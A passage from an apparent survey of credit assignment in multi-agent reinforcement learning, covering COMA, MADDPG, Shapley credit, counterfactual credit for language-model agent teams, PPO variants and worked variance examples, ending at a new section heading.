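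Like single-agent actor-critic methods, COMA is guaranteed to converge to a local optimum if its critic is compatible with the policy and the policy changes much more slowly than the critic. The deep networks in the COMA paper's experiments do not meet these conditions, so the guarantee does not apply to the version tested.

The baseline could require a lot of computation. A critic network with one output per joint action would need 100,000 outputs for five agents with ten actions each. COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of the agent being evaluated, so it needs only ten. One pass through the network gives both $Q(s,a)$ and all the Q-values needed for the baseline, and the algorithm can process all agents in a single batch.

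### A worked example

Two agents each choose A or B with equal probability, and the team receives:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 10 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 4 |

The average reward is 5, so when both agents play A the team advantage is 10 − 5 = 5, and an ordinary critic assigns this value to both agents. The counterfactual baseline gives each agent its own advantage. With agent 2 fixed on A, agent 1's actions yield 10 and 0, which average 5, so agent 1's advantage is 10 − 5 = 5. With agent 1 fixed on A, agent 2's actions yield 10 and 6, which average 8, so agent 2's advantage is 10 − 8 = 2.

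On average A is worth 8 to agent 1 and B is worth 2, which gives a true gradient of $0.25\times(8-2)=1.5$ for its log-odds of A. For agent 2 both actions are worth 5 on average, and its true gradient is zero. The four signals below all produce these gradients on average. They differ in the variance of the single-trial estimates:

| Signal that multiplies the score | Variance, agent 1 | Variance, agent 2 |
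|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 7.25 | 9.5 |
| Difference reward with default B | 4.25 | 2 |
| Team advantage | 1 | 3.25 |
| Counterfactual advantage | 1 | 1 |

For agent 2, the team advantage is 2.5, -0.5, -2.5 and 0.5 in the four outcomes, while the counterfactual advantage is 1, 1, -1 and -1. For agent 1, the two advantages are the same, because the average over its own two actions is 5 whatever agent 2 does. The difference reward helps agent 2 but is noisier than the team advantage for agent 1, because a fixed default action does not centre the signal around zero.

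Agent 2's remaining variance of 1 comes from the game. A is better for agent 2 when agent 1 plays A (10 against 6), and B is better when agent 1 plays B (4 against 0). The estimates therefore point in opposite directions depending on agent 1's choice, and reach zero only when averaged over trials.

### The StarCraft experiments of 2017

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles. They could not rerun a battle with one unit's action changed, so they could not use a simulator to compute difference rewards. Each unit was a separate agent, and the game's built-in program controlled an enemy team of the same composition. The researchers made the task much harder by limiting each unit's view to its firing range. A simple script that moved units into range and concentrated fire on one enemy at a time won 98% of five-marine battles with a full view and 66% with the limited one.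 All units received the same reward: damage dealt minus half the damage taken, 10 points per kill, and for a win 200 points plus the team's remaining health.

The comparison methods removed COMA's parts one at a time. In the independent versions, each agent's critic used only that agent's own history. "Central V" used a centralised critic that estimated the value of the state and sent every agent the same error signal. "Central Q and V" learned both values and gave every agent the team advantage, so it differed from COMA only in the baseline. Each method trained 35 times on each map. The mean win rates at the end, in percent, were:

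| Map (units per side) | Script | Independent V | Independent Q | Central V | Central Q and V | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 47 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 18 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 19 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

COMA had the highest average win rate of the learning methods on every map. It beat the centralised version with the team advantage by 4 to 10 points, though their 95% intervals overlap on every map except the one with wraiths. Centralising the critic generally made a bigger difference, as the team-advantage version beat the better independent version by 8 to 27 points. On the mixed map, the script beat every learning method's average.

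Foerster and colleagues also report steadier training with the counterfactual baseline than with "central V". As an agent's policy settles on one action, the baseline approaches that action's value, so the advantage and the updates shrink toward zero. They judge that joint exploration was a bigger obstacle to larger teams than the size of the critic. The next section covers later studies that measured more directly how much such baselines help.

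### MADDPG: the slope of a centralised critic

In the same year, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, used a centralised critic differently. Their method, MADDPG, trains a separate critic $Q^i$ for each agent on that agent's own reward, so it also works among rivals. Its policies are deterministic: agent $i$ observes $o^i$ and takes the action $\mu^i(o^i;\theta^i)$, which is a continuous quantity such as a force or a steering angle. A deterministic policy has no action probabilities and so no score function. The gradient comes from the chain rule instead:

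$$\nabla_{\theta^i}J^i=\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta^i}\mu^i(o^i)\;\nabla_{a^i}Q^i(x,a^1,\dots,a^N)\big|_{a^i=\mu^i(o^i)}\Big],$$

where $x$ can be all the agents' observations together. The second factor is the rate at which the critic's estimate changes when agent $i$ alters its own action slightly and the others keep theirs. The first factor converts that into changes of the parameters.

Suppose two robots push a cart with forces $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the reward is $-(f_1+f_2-4)^2$. If both push with force 1, the slope of the reward with respect to each robot's force is $-2(1+1-4)=4$, so both learn to push harder. If robot 2 also earns the team a bonus for something unrelated, robot 1's slope is still 4. MADDPG follows this kind of slope, so it discards whatever teammates add independently. However, it has no explicit comparison with what an agent might have done instead, and Foerster and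 colleagues write that it does not address credit assignment. The slope also reflects only small changes around the current action, and the critic must get it right, which is a stronger requirement than getting the value right.

Lowe and colleagues were mainly concerned with non-stationarity. Given every agent's actions, the probabilities of the next state do not depend on anyone's policy, so the agents can keep learning from old experience while their policies change. Computing the critic's training target still requires the other agents' next actions, and therefore either their current policies or approximations fitted to their behaviour.

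They also showed how quickly noise can grow with the number of agents. Suppose $N$ agents each choose between two actions at random, and the team receives 1 only if all choose the right one. The gradient estimate from a single trial is non-zero, and therefore points uphill, with probability $0.5^N$. (The proposition as printed rewards agreement on either action, but then the true gradient at even odds is zero, so the result holds only if agreement on one of the actions earns no reward.) With ten agents, the probability is 1 in 1,024. A perfect counterfactual baseline raises it to 11 in 1,024, because the advantage is also non-zero when an agent is the only one to choose wrongly. Almost every trial is still uninformative, which fits Foerster and colleagues' remark about exploration.

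According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), researchers no longer use MADDPG widely, though many methods adopted its centralised critic. COMA does not cover continuous actions, because its baseline sums over a finite list of actions. Huang (2027), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, returns to a default action, drawn at random from the agent's own past experience. In simulated motorway driving with two to seven cooperating vehicles, this outperformed COMA and several other methods. Huang argues that the obvious alternative, averaging the critic over actions sampled from the policy, biases the gradient. The proof above implies that it does not, as long as the samples are independent of the action the agent took. Huang's other objection is sounder. The critic may have had little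 training on the sampled actions, which makes the baseline a poor measure of the agent's contribution.

### Shapley credit

Changing one agent at a time can produce credits that don't add up to the team's reward. Suppose either of two robots could finish a job alone, and both work on it. Removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit for a job the team completed. If the job needs both robots, removing either one loses the whole reward, so the two credits add up to twice what the team earned.

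The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by considering every coalition, meaning every subset of the team. Let $v(S)$ be the result when only the members of $S$ contribute. Agent $i$'s credit is

$$\phi^i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what agent $i$ adds to coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of the $N!$ joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The formula averages the agent's marginal contribution over all joining orders. In the two robot examples it gives each robot half of the reward. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the formula to the successive actions of a single agent and lists the properties that make it attractive: the credits add up to the total, players with equal contributions get equal credit, and a player who contributes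 nothing gets none.

In the worked example, an absent agent plays B by default. When both agents play A, agent 1 adds $6-4=2$ if it joins first and $10-0=10$ if it joins second, so its credit is the average, 6. Agent 2 adds $0-4=-4$ if it joins first and $10-6=4$ if it joins second, so its credit is 0. The credits sum to 6, which is the gain over both agents playing B.

Shapley credit divides the gain fairly, but it does not give the team's gradient. Even after agent 1 has learned always to play A, agent 2 gets a credit of 0 for both A and B, so it never learns that A would raise the reward from 6 to 10. This happens because Shapley credit gives weight to coalitions in which the teammate plays the default, here B, and A is the worse choice against B. The counterfactual advantage does distinguish between the two actions. Making A the default solves the problem, so Shapley credit brings back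 the difficulty of choosing a default, which COMA had removed.

The other drawback is the amount of computation. According to Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *CASI*, exact credit for $m$ contributors needs $2^m-1$ evaluations if the empty coalition counts as zero, which is 31 for five contributors and 1,023 for ten. Removing each contributor in turn takes only $m+1$. Multi-agent researchers have tried to learn the coalition values instead. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces this work from SQDDPG, a 2020 method that built the Shapley value into a critic, and describes learning so many coalition values as notoriously unstable. It trains the credits to satisfy the Shapley properties directly, without computing the formula.

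### Removing one language model from a team

Teams of language models have the same problem. Typically, one model plans or reasons while others search, run tools or write the answer, and often the only feedback is whether the final answer was right. Each agent's action is a long text, so its score function is a sum over words or word fragments. Critics take a lot of compute to train and their training is unstable, so many researchers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use a critic. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

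Credit methods for teams of language-model agents vary widely. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one in which a language model reads the whole interaction and assesses each agent, and another in which a language model writes a program that computes the credits. Explicit counterfactuals were still rare, at least for single messages. Of the 84 works up to May 2026 that Zhang (2026) collected in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, only one estimated what would have happened without a particular message.

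Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, compute the counterfactual by running the team again without one agent. In their set-up for mathematical problems, a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver reads it and answers. The Solver also answers the same prompt without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the team's result minus the Solver's solo result, so it is 1 if only the team was right, -1 if only the solo answer was right, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong.

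The proof that subtracting the counterfactual result leaves the gradient unbiased uses the same argument as for other baselines. It assumes that, given the prompt and the other agents' parameters, the counterfactual result does not depend on what the removed agent wrote in the current run. This holds for the Thinker because the Solver's solo answer is sampled afresh, without the Thinker's text. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver instead learns from a weighted mixture of the team's result and its own solo result, with more weight on the team's when the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

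Unbiasedness does not guarantee lower variance. Li and colleagues prove that the variance falls if the solo result is closer to the best possible baseline than zero is, but they do not claim that this condition always holds. With right-or-wrong rewards, if the size of the score is unrelated to success, subtracting a single solo result reduces the variance only when the team succeeds more than half the time.

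A baseline of zero is also a weak comparison, because GRPO already subtracts the group's average reward. Suppose the team is right 80% of the time and the Solver alone 70%. The signal that multiplies the Thinker's score then has a mean square of 0.8 with the raw reward, 0.38 after subtracting the solo result, 0.16 after subtracting only the group average, and 0.37 after subtracting both. COMA's baseline cancels noise because it keeps the teammates' actual actions, so their randomness affects both terms. A freshly sampled solo answer adds noise of its own. By this calculation, any advantage over shared-reward GRPO must come from elsewhere, such as the Solver's altered reward or the way the later normalisation steps weight different prompts.

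Li and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems. On the 500-problem test from the same source, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model in both roles | Untrained | Shared reward | Counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 54.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 46.4 | 78.0 | 79.4 |

All four differences favour counterfactual credit, but each comes from a single run and amounts to between 5 and 11 problems, and the sampling error of one score is about 2 points. Results on other tests were mixed. On a set of competition problems, counterfactual credit gained 10 to 15 points with three of the models and lost 12.5 with the fourth. With a different optimiser, a 7B OLMo model did worse with counterfactual credit than with the shared reward on the 500 problems (84.4% against 87.0%). The method also needs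 more computation, since every prompt requires extra solo answers, and the computing budgets were not equalised.

### Shapley credit for language models

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner splits a question into subtasks and workers solve them with search and other tools. The same 8B model fills every role. Each agent's reward combines the team's result, the share of its tool calls that worked, and a credit that the paper derives from the Shapley value. A worker's credit is the team's result minus the result with that worker's contribution masked out, which is only the term of the Shapley sum where the agent joins last. The planner's credit is a scaled average of its workers' positive credits.

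Unlike running the team again, masking leaves the rest of the transcript unchanged. If the planner chose a later subtask in response to a worker's findings, the masked transcript still reflects those findings. The independence assumption in Li and colleagues' proof then fails, and subtracting the baseline can bias the gradient.

SHARP averaged 32.56 over four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best team method without individual credits and 27.89 for a single agent trained with GRPO. On MuSiQue, whose questions each require several linked facts, the score was 47.00 without the credits, 47.60 with credit for the planner only, 48.00 with credit for the workers only and 50.76 with both. The share of workers with negative credit fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share with positive credit rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, leaving more than 80% with exactly zero credit. According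 to the paper, this may mean that much of the work is redundant or neutral. But when two workers find the same fact, each gets zero credit even if the answer depended on it, so the team could not necessarily drop all the workers with zero credit.

Cheng and colleagues prove that such shortcuts lose information. With four or more contributors, the results for each one alone, for the team without each one, and for the whole team do not in general determine the Shapley credits, because changing the value of a middle-sized coalition changes its members' credits but none of those results. If contributions simply add up, however, all the rules agree and the extra evaluations are unnecessary.

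Their own system computes the full sum. A language model at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu writes five search queries at once, and the system merges the advertisements they retrieve. Although one model writes all the queries, the system must still divide a single reward among five contributions. It retrieves each query's results once and stores them, so a fixed evaluator can score all 31 subsets with little computation. Each query then gets a bounded bonus or penalty according to its credit. These adjustments sum to zero, so they change the gradient but not the average advantage.

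To check their credits, Cheng and colleagues replayed advertising auctions for 1,200 requests and computed Shapley values from the replays. Their credits had a median cosine similarity of 0.42 with these reference values, compared with 0.39 for scoring each query alone and 0.23 for leaving out each query in turn. With a second version of the evaluator, their credits were no better than scoring each query alone. Over five training runs, policies trained with Shapley credit reached an average value of 66.7 on held-out auctions, compared with 55.0 when each query was scored alone and 43.3 when every query received the same reward.

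The model had started at 60.3, so both simpler methods made it worse. A shared reward gives a valid gradient, which suggests that the fault lay partly in what the methods optimised. They all trained on the fixed evaluator rather than the auctions themselves, and a policy can improve on one while getting worse on the other. In a seven-day trial on 10% of live traffic, the Shapley-trained policy raised the main measure of advertiser value by 3.51% over the existing production system. The trial does not separate the effect of the credit rule from that of the rest of the training.

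## Tests of credit assignment: variance, centralised critics and hidden contributions, 2020–2026

In the 2017 StarCraft tests, COMA only narrowly beat a version that gave every agent the same team advantage. Later work cast further doubt on the value of individual credit, as methods that didn't assign it did well on standard benchmarks. Theorists also worked out how much noise a shared signal adds and how much of that noise a counterfactual baseline can remove.

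### How noise grows with the team

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compared two estimates of agent $i$'s gradient. The centralised estimate multiplies the agent's score by $Q(s,a)$, the value of the joint action. The decentralised estimate multiplies it by $\bar Q^i(s,a^i)$, which already averages over the co-players' actions. Both have the same mean, so their variances differ only through their mean squares. Once agent $i$'s action is given, the mean square of $Q$ exceeds the square of its mean by exactly its variance. In any one state, the centralised estimate therefore has extra variance of

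$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\nabla\log\pi^i(a^i\mid s)\big\|^2\;\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(s,a)\mid a^i\big)\Big].$$

The two-agent example from the discussion of COMA shows the size of this term. The team receives 10 for (A, A), 6 for (A, B), 0 for (B, A) and 4 for (B, B). Agent 1's estimate had a variance of 7.25 with the raw team reward, and has a variance of 6.25 if agent 1 uses its own average values instead, 8 for A and 2 for B. The difference of 1 comes from agent 2's choice, which moves the reward 2 above or below the average for either of agent 1's actions. This gives the reward a variance of 4, which is multiplied by the squared score of 0.25.

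To divide this variance among several co-players, Kuba and colleagues imagine that the agents choose one after another. Each agent adds the difference between the expected return after its choice and the expected return before it. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, which leaves the team advantage:

$$A(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^N A^i\big(s,(a^1,\dots,a^{i-1}),a^i\big).$$

When both agents play A in the example, the team advantage of 5 splits into 3 for agent 1 (from 5 to 8) and 2 for agent 2 (from 8 to 10). The variances also add, because each term averages to zero given the earlier choices. The team reward's variance of 13 is 9 from agent 1 plus 4 from agent 2.

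This leads to a bound. Let $B_i$ be the largest size of agent $i$'s score and $\epsilon_j$ the largest counterfactual advantage that agent $j$ can have. Over an episode, the extra variance is at most

$$\frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2}\sum_{j\neq i}\epsilon_j^2,$$

which can grow in proportion to the number of co-players. Simple games reach this rate. Take again the agent whose actions pay 3 and 1, with teammates that each add 10 or 0 at random and the mean reward as its baseline. Every teammate adds 6.25 to the variance, while the true gradient stays at 0.5. With one teammate, 25 trials bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient. With ten, it takes 250.

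The variance cannot keep growing if the reward has a fixed range, as when a team's answer is scored only as right or wrong. The proof also adds the variances of separate time steps, which is exact only if the steps are uncorrelated, and in real episodes they generally are not. The one-step result does not need this assumption.

### The optimal baseline

For COMA's estimate, the corresponding bound is $(\epsilon_iB_i)^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, which does not contain the number of agents. It does depend on agent $i$'s own advantage, which can be large if, for instance, one agent can undo everyone else's mistakes.

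However, COMA does not always beat a decentralised critic. In the two-agent example, its estimates have a variance of 1 for each agent. If each agent instead knew its own average values exactly and subtracted the mean reward of 5 from them, agent 1's estimate would be 1.5 in every trial and agent 2's would be 0, so neither estimate would have any variance. But those averages are hard to learn because they change whenever a co-player's policy changes.

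Nor is COMA's baseline the best one that depends on the co-players' actions. Kuba and colleagues fix those actions and write the variance as a function of the baseline $b$. The mean gradient does not depend on $b$, so only the mean square matters, and it is a quadratic:

$$b^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla\log\pi^i\|^2\big]-2b\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q\,\|\nabla\log\pi^i\|^2\big]+\text{constant}.$$

Its minimum is at

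$$b^*(s,a^{-i})=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a^i}\big[Q(s,a)\,\|\nabla\log\pi^i(a^i\mid s)\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{a^i}\big[\|\nabla\log\pi^i(a^i\mid s)\|^2\big]}.$$

COMA's baseline weights each action's value by its probability alone. The optimal baseline also weights it by the squared score, which is larger for rare actions. Suppose an agent takes the better of two actions, worth 3 and 1, with probability 0.9. COMA's baseline is 2.8, and the single-trial gradient estimates are 0.02 after the common action and 1.62 after the rare one. The optimal baseline is 1.2, and both estimates equal the true gradient, 0.18. With two actions and one parameter, the optimal baseline always makes both estimates exact, because its weights are the two probabilities swapped.

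With more than two actions, even the optimal baseline can leave some variance in the gradient estimate. Kuba and colleagues give an example with three actions, which have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values of 2, 1 and 100. Replacing COMA's baseline of 11.7 with the optimal one, about 44, reduces the variance from 1,015 to 673.

Computing $b^*$ exactly requires the size of the score for every action, and a neural network's score may have around 10,000 components. Kuba and colleagues therefore compute the score with respect to the network's final outputs, which often number only about ten.

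In experiments by Kuba and colleagues, COMA earned higher rewards with this baseline on three easy StarCraft maps. They also added the baseline to a multi-agent version of PPO, a widely used policy gradient method (see the section on IPPO and MAPPO below), and its win rate on one hard map rose from zero to 90%. That gain is over a weakened PPO. To compare like with like, they had removed PPO's usual advantage estimator, which relies on state values rather than action values. The variation in gradient size fell by about two thirds on one StarCraft map, but by only 3 to 9% on four simulated robots whose joints or limbs were separate agents. Each result averages five runs.

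### What a centralised critic can and cannot teach

Many papers after COMA and MADDPG credited centralised critics with better cooperation and steadier training. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) disputed this, and *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis. If both critics are accurate, a critic that receives every agent's history and actions gives each agent the same expected gradient as one that receives only that agent's own. The variance of the gradient estimate is at least as high with the centralised critic, because its values also vary with the other agents' observations and actions.

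The Climb Game, a standard test from the 1990s, makes the first result concrete. Both agents receive:

| | Agent 2 plays X | Agent 2 plays Y | Agent 2 plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays X | 11 | -30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays Y | -30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays Z | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, X, Y and Z have expected rewards of about -6.3, -7.7 and 3.7 for agent 1, and -6.3, -5.7 and 1.7 for agent 2, so both move towards Z. A centralised critic learns that (X, X) gives a reward of 11, but the policy gradient averages that 11 with the -30. Over 50 runs per method, Lyu and colleagues found that agents with either kind of critic ended at (Z, Z), which gives 5, while a single controller choosing both actions reached (X, X). (Z, Z) is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 would gain by switching to Y, and agent 1 would then gain by doing the same. Longer training should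 therefore reach a reward of 7, but not 11.

These results are consistent with the 2017 experiments, in which centralising the critic raised win rates. The theorem assumes that the critics have finished learning. A centralised critic can be easier to train, because the value of a joint action does not shift with every change in a co-player's policy. So it may still help in practice by improving the estimates, even though the target is the same.

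A critic that receives the state but not the agents' histories has a more serious flaw, which is that it can undervalue gathering information. Suppose an agent can lose 0.1 in reward to look at a hidden coin, or skip this, and then gets 1 for naming the side facing up. Looking gives a total of 0.9, and skipping gives 0.5 on average. But the state records only which side is up, so for each side the critic averages the second step's value over episodes with and without a look. Because that value is the same whether or not the agent looked, the critic rates looking as 0.1 worse than skipping. Even if the critic estimates these averages exactly, an agent that learns from it stops looking.

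Lyu and colleagues prove that this bias can arise whenever agents observe only part of the state, and that in general it has no upper limit. The bias comes from using the critic's estimate in place of later rewards. The gradient stays unbiased if the agent uses the actual return and subtracts a state value only as a baseline. COMA uses the critic's $Q(s,a)$ directly, so a state-based version can be biased.

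They recommend a critic that receives both the state and the histories. This critic avoids that bias, and although its theoretical variance is even higher, they found the trade-off usually worthwhile. On most tasks across a wide range of common benchmarks, they found no significant difference between critics. They attribute this partly to the benchmarks, since in many of them little is hidden from the agents. Decentralised critics did better on tasks that favoured stable policies.

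### IPPO and MAPPO

Methods based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO) did most to weaken the case for explicit credit assignment. Ordinary policy gradient methods discard each batch of experience after one gradient step, whereas PPO takes several steps on the same batch. Because the policy changes after the first step, PPO weights each sample by the ratio $\varrho=\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$. It also clips this ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that a sample stops moving the policy further from the old one once the ratio reaches a limit.

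Independent PPO (IPPO, 2020) runs PPO separately for each agent, and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO, 2021) adds a centralised critic and gives all agents the same team advantage. Neither has a counterfactual baseline or any other rule for dividing a shared reward. Kuba and colleagues nevertheless acknowledged that independent learners performed excellently in some tasks. COMA had led in 2017, but they reported that it did badly on the harder StarCraft maps, so they tested it only on easy ones.

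The variance calculation suggests why a shared signal can be enough. The team advantage is correct on average, so its only problem is noise, which shrinks with more data. In the example with ten teammates, a batch of 10,000 independent trials reduces the standard error to 0.08, well below the gradient of 0.5. A team of that size can average out the noise if experience is easy to collect. This should stop working at some larger team size, and a 2026 study of traffic lights reached that point.

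### Whose rewards, whose ratios

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, analyse PPO for teams in which each agent has its own reward and the aim is to maximise the sum. A designer must choose whose rewards to count in agent $i$'s advantage, and whose probability ratios to multiply into its weight:

$$A_i=\sum_{j\in S^A_i}r_j-b_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{j\in S^R_i}\varrho_j.$$

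IPPO uses only the agent's own reward and ratio. MAPPO uses every agent's reward but only the agent's own ratio. Running ordinary PPO on the joint action, as if the team were one agent, uses every agent's reward and ratio.

Each choice can be written as a symmetric matrix of zeros and ones, $S^A$ for the rewards in each advantage and $S^R$ for the ratios in each weight, with a one in row $i$ and column $j$ if agent $i$ counts agent $j$. The objective is the sum of $w_iA_i$ over all agents. Before the first step on a batch, every ratio is 1. Agent $m$'s parameters affect every term whose weight contains $\varrho_m$, and each of those terms contributes the rewards in its advantage. Reward $r_j$ therefore enters agent $m$'s gradient once for every agent that counts both $m$'s ratio and $j$'s reward. That number is the entry for $m$ and $j$ in $S^RS^A$, so the expected gradient at this point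 depends on the two choices only through this product.

With two agents, pairing each agent's own ratio with both rewards gives the same gradient as pairing both ratios with each agent's own reward. Using both ratios and both rewards doubles the gradient, which amounts to a larger step size.

After the first step the choices separate, because ratios multiply while rewards add. If $\chi_j^2$ is the variance of agent $j$'s ratio, the variance of a product of independent ratios is

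$$\prod_j(1+\chi_j^2)-1.$$

Suppose every agent has two actions and raises the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.6, the largest change that clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 does not affect. Each agent's ratio then has a variance of 0.04. The product of ten agents' ratios has a variance of 0.48, and the product of 196 has a variance of nearly 2,200. Zhao and Li conclude that designers should do all aggregation in the advantage and keep each agent's ratio separate.

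The variance formula is sound, but the proof that the joint ratio always gives a noisier gradient has a gap, because it assumes the ratios are independent of the rewards, although both depend on the same actions. The claim that the other agents' ratios add nothing also holds only for the first gradient step on each batch. In later steps, an agent's own ratio corrects for the change in its own policy, but its actions are still evaluated against the co-players' old policies. The joint ratio also corrects for the co-players' changes, though its noise may well outweigh this benefit.

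In one of Zhao and Li's synthetic games, 20 agents stand in a ring, and one action rewards the agent that takes it but harms the next two. Agents that counted only their own rewards ended with a team return of -159, while those that also counted their immediate neighbours' rewards reached 158. In three other games, an agent's own reward already reflected most of the harm it caused, and the best setting was to count nobody else's rewards or only the nearest neighbours', even where agents affected others further away. At ordinary step sizes, the joint ratio performed as well as separate ratios with up to 160 agents. It did 4 to 8% worse with 320 agents, and became unstable sooner with more aggressive updates.

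The traffic test used a simulated 28-by-7 street grid with a learning agent at each of its 196 signals. Each agent's reward reflected the queues, delays and flow at its own junction. With separate ratios throughout, the results over three runs were:

| Rewards in the advantage | Team return | Average queue | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own junction | 1,652.8 | 6.77 | 298 |
| Plus neighbours one step away | 1,663.7 | 6.68 | 276 |
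| Plus neighbours two steps away | 1,663.8 | 6.50 | 259 |
| All 196 junctions | 1,068.1 | 15.62 | 969 |

Agents trained with the team-wide advantage, as in MAPPO, barely improved during training. Results for the three local settings differed by little more than the spread between runs. Training with a joint ratio over all 196 agents also failed, even with a local advantage, reaching a return of about 1,071.

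This is strong evidence that shared credit breaks down in large teams, at least when the reward separates into local parts. Most benchmarks, including StarCraft, provide only one team reward, so a designer cannot drop the distant parts. Baselines for individual agents aim to reduce the same noise without needing that separation. Zhao and Li cite one such method from March 2026, Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation, which includes a proof that its baselines leave the policy gradient unchanged. Their traffic experiment compares only the choices of rewards and ratios, so it does not test whether such a baseline would have made the team-wide advantage work.

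### Hidden gifts

All these analyses concern noise or bias in a signal that contains information about each agent's contribution. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) introduces a task in which that information is unusually hard to use. Two agents move around a small grid. Each has its own locked door and earns 0.5 for opening it. If both doors open, each agent receives a further 1 and the episode ends. There is only one key, so the agent that uses it first must drop it for the other to find.

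Each agent sees only the nine cells around it. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether it was there from the start or the other agent left it, so the drop is a hidden gift. Malenfant and Richards call this the Manitokan task, after a practice among Indigenous peoples of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for strangers to use. An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after opening its own door, but it gains from the drop only later, and only if the other agent has already learned to pick up a key and open a door.

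The experiments compared nine learning methods with ten runs each, and every run used 32 copies of the environment for 10,000 episodes. The methods included COMA, MAPPO, IPPO and a plain actor-critic policy gradient. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN learn a team value and divide it among the agents. MAVEN adds more deliberate exploration, and SAF adds a communication channel. All policies used recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step.

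A random policy opens both doors in only a few per cent of episodes, and every method ended below that level. MAPPO, IPPO and SAF still learned to open individual doors, whereas COMA, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN almost entirely stopped dropping the key and lost much of their individual reward. Even when agents were told whether their door was open and whether they held the key, COMA, MAPPO, QMIX and the plain policy gradient did no better than random.

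Malenfant and Richards then gave each agent its own previous action as an input, so that its memory could record that it had dropped the key. With this change, the plain policy gradient agents earned the collective reward far more often than random agents, but COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed.

The first result is therefore partly due to missing information. In the standard model of partial observation, which Lyu and colleagues use, an agent's history includes its past actions as well as its observations, so policies without past actions could not condition on the full history. The later failures are harder to explain. COMA's baseline adds no bias, so its failure must have another cause, perhaps the critic's estimates or how rarely the agents succeeded. PPO's clipping may explain MAPPO's failure, but Malenfant and Richards leave the cause open.

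The policy gradient theorem still holds in this task. The dropping agent's score is multiplied by a return that includes the collective reward, so the gradient estimate is correct on average whether or not anyone sees the drop. In experiments with two agents, six actions and at most 150 steps, several sophisticated methods failed where a simpler one succeeded. Larger teams would face a longer delay between the drop and the reward, while richer observations or explicit communication might make the problem easier.

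The plain policy gradient's success rate varied widely. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the collective reward, which depends on a co-player whose policy keeps changing, and propose adding a term to the gradient. This term is a second derivative of the expected collective reward with respect to both agents' parameters, divided by the average log-probability of the co-player's action. A "self-correction" version replaces the co-player's policy with the agent's own, so the agent doesn't need access to other agents' parameters.

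The derivation is less rigorous than the others in this section. It differentiates the collective reward as if it were a smooth function of the parameters, whereas in the policy gradient theorem the parameters affect reward only through action probabilities. It also replaces the average of a product with a product of averages. The support for the term therefore comes from the experiments.

In longer runs of about 26,000 episodes, policy gradient agents reached fairly high success rates with or without the correction term. The correction slightly lowered the variance of the success rate, and the self-correction lowered it most. A bonus for keeping the policy random had almost no effect after the early episodes.

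Malenfant and Richards also tried two versions of LOLA, the method that inspired the self-correction term, in which an agent differentiates through its co-player's next update. Both reached median success rates comparable to self-correction's but learned less stably, and they scored below the plain policy gradient on the study's overall measure of collective success. The comparison is not entirely even, because LOLA needs the co-player's policy, while self-correction needs the collective part of the reward to be identified in advance.

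## Making separate updates improve the team, 2021–2026

Better credit assignment gives each agent a more accurate estimate of its own gradient. But even with perfect gradients, agents can make the team worse if they all update at once. Each gradient measures how the return changes as one agent's policy changes and the others' stay fixed, so it is only reliable for small changes, and training steps are not always small.

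### Two improvements that add up to a loss

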